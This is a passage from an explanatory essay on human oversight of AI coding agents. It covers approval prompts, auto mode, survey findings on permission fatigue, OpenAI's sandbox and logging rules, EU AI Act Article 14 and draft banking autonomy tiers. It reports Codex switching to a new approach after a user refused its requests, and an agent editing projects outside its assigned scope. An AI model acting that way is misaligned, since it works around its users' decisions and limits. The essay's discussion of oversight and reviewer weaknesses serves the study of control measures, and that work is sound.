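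Both interpretations probably describe some users. To learn which is more common, Anthropic could plant a visible mistake in automatically approved sessions and record how many people interrupt before the agent builds on it.

Anthropic has also called the agent's own stops to ask for clarification an important kind of oversight. The February report found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode, now the default, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions. The new default may therefore remove some useful questions along with the routine prompts, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on how many.

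### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 study helps explain why people want different settings. The researchers based their survey questions about permissions on their interviews, and 107 of the 115 respondents answered them.

Scope strongly influenced whether people granted access. About 81% were more likely to grant it when it had clear limits, and 82% when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. 67% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Their attention to scope didn't always protect them. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too.

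Respondents also distinguished between risks. Nearly all (98%) were comparatively willing to let an agent read without changing anything, while 69% were less willing to let it delete files and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Default settings broadly follow the same order. But 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and a default that allows reading in general doesn't prevent that. Claude Code users who share this view have to write a rule that blocks access to files containing such data.

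Time pressure could override all of this. One interviewee, with three hours left before a deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result afterwards. Another objected that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. About 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

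Fatigue also built up gradually. A third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

These answers probably make people look more careful than they are. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but the researchers did not check these claims by watching people work. They also recruited volunteers through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about the subject. The survey is better evidence of what people consider when they read a request than of how often they read one.

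Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, and one interviewee's experience shows why. After the interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, Codex stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with those refusals.

### Settings that organisations impose

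A company can take some of these decisions away from individual users. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this for its own staff. Administrators set requirements that users can't override, and the published example rules out running Codex without a sandbox. The company also adds employees' usual development folders to the sandbox in advance to make it convenient to work in.

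Its network rules let Codex reach expected destinations without approval, block certain others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Command rules work similarly. For example, Codex can view proposed code changes or read a computing cluster's logs outside the sandbox without approval, while specific dangerous commands require approval or are blocked. Other requests to leave the sandbox go to the automated reviewer.

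OpenAI also logs users' requests, approval decisions, the results of tool calls and blocked network connections. If security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and the security team reviews its analysis. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often its network rules block or interrupt people and where the rules need adjusting. A company needs this kind of information to measure how much its checkpoints reduce an agent's usefulness, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many approval prompts its rules removed or how much harm they prevented.

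Claude Code's administrators have similar powers. They can set a default mode for the organisation, but employees can still switch to another mode after a session starts. To prevent employees from using auto mode or bypassing checks, an administrator has to disable that mode separately. Claude Code also ignores any setting in a project's own files that would turn on either mode, so downloading someone else's code can't loosen a user's controls in this way.

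Organisations have also used central settings to loosen control. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, partly to stop maintaining lists of permitted commands by hand. A uniform setting is easier to manage and audit, but it can't suit a developer's test project and a database of patient records equally well.

### What regulators and sector guidance ask for

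Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most coding agents fall outside that category. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying too much on its output, override that output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

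Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they must spend on a review, so a provider could offer a stop button and an override without showing that anyone uses them well.

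The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the latest consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) goes into much more detail about how people actually review. It proposes a standard record of what an agent may do, where, with how much autonomy and under which controls. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, but the document is a working draft for comment and is not binding. It appeared after US banking regulators excluded agents in April 2026 from their guidance on managing model risk.

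The draft defines five levels of autonomy, T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An institution can't claim T2 just by displaying an approval prompt, and if its logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

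To tell the difference, Hsu and colleagues suggest checking how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the prompt names the resource. They also suggest periodically inserting harmless proposals that contain a material error and measuring how many the reviewers catch. This last test is the most informative of the four, since rejection rates alone are weak evidence of how careful reviewers are, and a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was away. The draft sets no pass mark for any measure, so two banks with the same catch rate could reach different conclusions.

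By this standard, manual approval in Claude Code would probably not qualify as T2 for a typical user. The testers nominally reviewed every action but missed 86% of the dangerous commands. But the profile applies to one institution's use of an agent, not to a product, and a bank with trained reviewers and few prompts might do much better.

In the draft, a higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. At T4, nobody approves actions beforehand, but software blocks anything outside fixed limits and the agent stops in a tested safe state when it can't continue. Hsu and colleagues argue that this may be safer than T3 with an unreliable person as the fallback. They also rank actions by how reversible they are, from reading a file to moving money or giving another agent access. On that scale alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised poses less risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for someone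 to approve with a click.

A profile also ordinarily lapses when the agent gets a new model, or when the software around the model changes in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. Claude Code's new default could well count as such a change, in which case a bank that accepted it would have to repeat some of its tests. Frequent product updates could make this expensive, but results obtained with manual approval are weak evidence of how the agent behaves under an automated reviewer.

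### Whether the defaults rest on measurement

The published defaults rest mostly on judgement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a probability of harm above which its product asks for approval, or a calculation that weighs expected harm against the usefulness lost by asking. Claude Code's reviewer works from descriptions of actions, such as force-pushing or deleting shared files. OpenAI says its reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones with enough authorisation from the user, but a model has to interpret these categories.

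Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic compared the automated reviewer with human testers, commissioned attacks on it and examined real sessions. The results support choosing the reviewer over typical manual approval, with the limitations described earlier, but they don't show which actions the reviewer should block or which should still go to a person. To decide that, Anthropic would also need to know how often each type of action does harm, how serious the harm is, and how much usefulness is lost when the agent stops to ask.

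The February report found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API. A rule of always asking before an irreversible action would therefore mean roughly eight questions per 1,000 actions, which may be less disruptive than it sounds. However, Claude classified the actions from limited context, and some were probably tests. The share could also be much higher for an agent that mainly sends messages.

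Every default implies a threshold for how much expected harm justifies asking for approval, even if no threshold is published. Suppose a company makes its agent ask before each push to a shared repository, and each question takes 80 seconds of someone's time, including getting back to other work. If reviewers catch 90% of dangerous pushes, the rule is worthwhile when the average push carries expected harm equivalent to at least a minute and a half of that person's time. The threshold rises to almost ten minutes if reviewers catch only 13.6%. A company that finds ten minutes implausibly high should stop requiring approval or improve the review.

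The records that Hsu and colleagues recommend would provide some of the data for this calculation. Approval times roughly measure the burden of a question, and planted errors measure how much protection it provides. To estimate how often real actions are dangerous, a company would still need experts to examine a random sample of them, including those the agent took without asking for approval.
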